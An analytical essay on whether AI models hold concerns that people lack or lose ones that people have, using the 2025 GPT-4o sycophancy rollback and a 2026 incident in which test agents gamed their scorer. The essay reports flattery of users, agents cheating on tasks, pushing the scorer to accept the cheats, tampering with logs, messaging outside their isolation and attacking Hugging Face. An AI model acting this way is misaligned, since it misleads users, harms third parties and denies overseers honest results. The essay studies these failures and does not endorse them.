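In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

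This looks like an invented concern with approval, but a change in weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while user ratings score them 5 and 9. If $w$ is the share of the total weight that goes to user ratings, then

$$\text{honest} = 8(1-w) + 5w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 5(1-w) + 9w$$

The honest answer wins when $w$ is below about 0.43. Above that the flattering answer wins, although neither signal is new and each still scores both answers as it did before. The model's behaviour could flip this way even if it had no concern that people lack. People like to please one another too, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

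The flattery also doesn't show that the model valued approval for its own sake. Training may have left it with only a habit of agreeing. OpenAI's first remedy was to change the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. If a few sentences were enough to remove most of the flattery, a habit would explain that better than a goal would. But a model that wanted approval might also follow the new instructions, because it could learn from them what would now earn approval.

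Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a model for an honest review of an essay and varying who supposedly wrote it. A model with a habit of praise would praise every essay, while one that sought the user's approval would praise the user's essay and might be harsh about a rival's. Even then, approval might matter to the model only as a sign that its answer was useful.

OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and users who tried it liked it, but immediate user approval is a poor way to detect a model that has learned to win that approval. The launch process included no test for flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

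### Agents that studied how their test was scored

A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test AI agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, which evaluates AI systems, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct what had happened. They concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, not stealing the answers. No designer would have listed understanding the scorer among the things an agent should care about.

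The order of events suggests that the agents wanted this understanding for a purpose. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. An agent trying to get its cheats accepted has good reason to study the scorer, even if it doesn't value understanding for its own sake.

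A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum offered a similar explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. But the designers meant the test to measure hacking skill, so fooling the scorer was not the task they had in mind. If "the task" means getting a passing score, the agents may have been pursuing a score that people want only as a measure of something else. That would still be an invented concern, though a different one from curiosity about scorers.

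Training may also have rewarded agents so often for studying scorers that they now do it whenever they can. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Evidence of reinforcement would explain where the behaviour came from, but not whether it is a habit or a goal, because repeated reward can produce either.

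The agents' written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of their motives. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that 7 percent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. A LessWrong discussion of the report quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. If that agent ran on the same model as the others, whatever drove the others didn't always outweigh other concerns.

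An experimenter could tell agents that their scores were final and leave them with spare time and access to the scorer. Agents that had wanted only a higher score would stop studying the scorer if they believed this. Those that continued might value understanding it for its own sake, or might just be repeating what had worked in training. One way to help distinguish these explanations would be to let agents continue only if they gave up something else they usually choose.

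### Whether human text supplies every human concern

If *Alignment is proven tractable* is right that learning from human writing gives language models human-like values by default, the models are unlikely to be missing any of the concerns that humans have.

ValueLex provides some support. Models trained only to predict text produced 564 different value words in a total of 11,652, far more variety than models given further training produced in four times as many words. Their words fell into four groups resembling the broad regions of Schwartz's circle of values. One model listed family, money, faith and friends.

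But the same kind of model, asked to complete a sentence beginning with "I", wrote a question about whether it could upgrade its computer's memory, continuing the text as some person on the internet might have. It probably included "faith" in its list for the same reason. A model that can imitate a priest and a gambler has learned the concerns of both, but neither set necessarily guides what it does as an assistant.

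Later training selects among these possibilities. Biedma and colleagues got words that were more uniform and closer to professional standards from models that had been through such training. The training may have weakened concerns such as faith and family, or it may only have taught models not to claim them. An assistant that truthfully says it has no family may still treat a user's family as important.

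The argument from human text is strongest against the possibility that a model completely fails to understand a concern. It is weaker support for the claim that the concern carries any weight in the model's choices, and weakest against invented concerns. OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' ratings after the model had already learned from human writing, and any later reward can add a concern in the same way.

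### Why an omission is harder to observe

People tend to notice an invented concern because the model does something that needs explaining. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, and investigators could ask why the agents gave so much weight to a scorer. Some invented concerns stay hidden for longer when they resemble something people want, as a liking for jargon resembles expertise, but even then there is an action to examine.

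People can notice an omission only if they expect the missing behaviour. Suppose a user asks for a plan for a retirement home, and the model suggests a good clinic but no common room. The model may lack any concern for friendship, or it may have assumed that the residents already had somewhere to meet. If it suggests a common room, it may only be copying the typical retirement home. A model that follows instructions can also serve concerns it doesn't have, because users mention what matters to them.

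Repeating the test helps less than one might expect. If a concern affects a fraction $p$ of a model's choices, the chance of seeing no sign of it in $n$ independent tests is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 300 tests show no sign of a concern, a researcher can be 95 percent confident only that $p$, the chance of seeing a sign in any one test, is below about 1 percent. Those tests also cover only the situations the researcher chose. A concern might affect a model's advice to a lonely user even if it never affects the model's plans for buildings.

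The list of values a study uses makes one kind of error easier to find than the other. Schwartz's questionnaires could reveal that a model lacks something people value, but not that it values something else as well. Ye and colleagues' list comes from text that models wrote, so it can't include a concern that no model expresses. Their method could in principle find an invented concern, but the software that names the values was trained on human values and might give an unfamiliar concern the nearest familiar name. For example, it might label a fondness for being scored highly as achievement.
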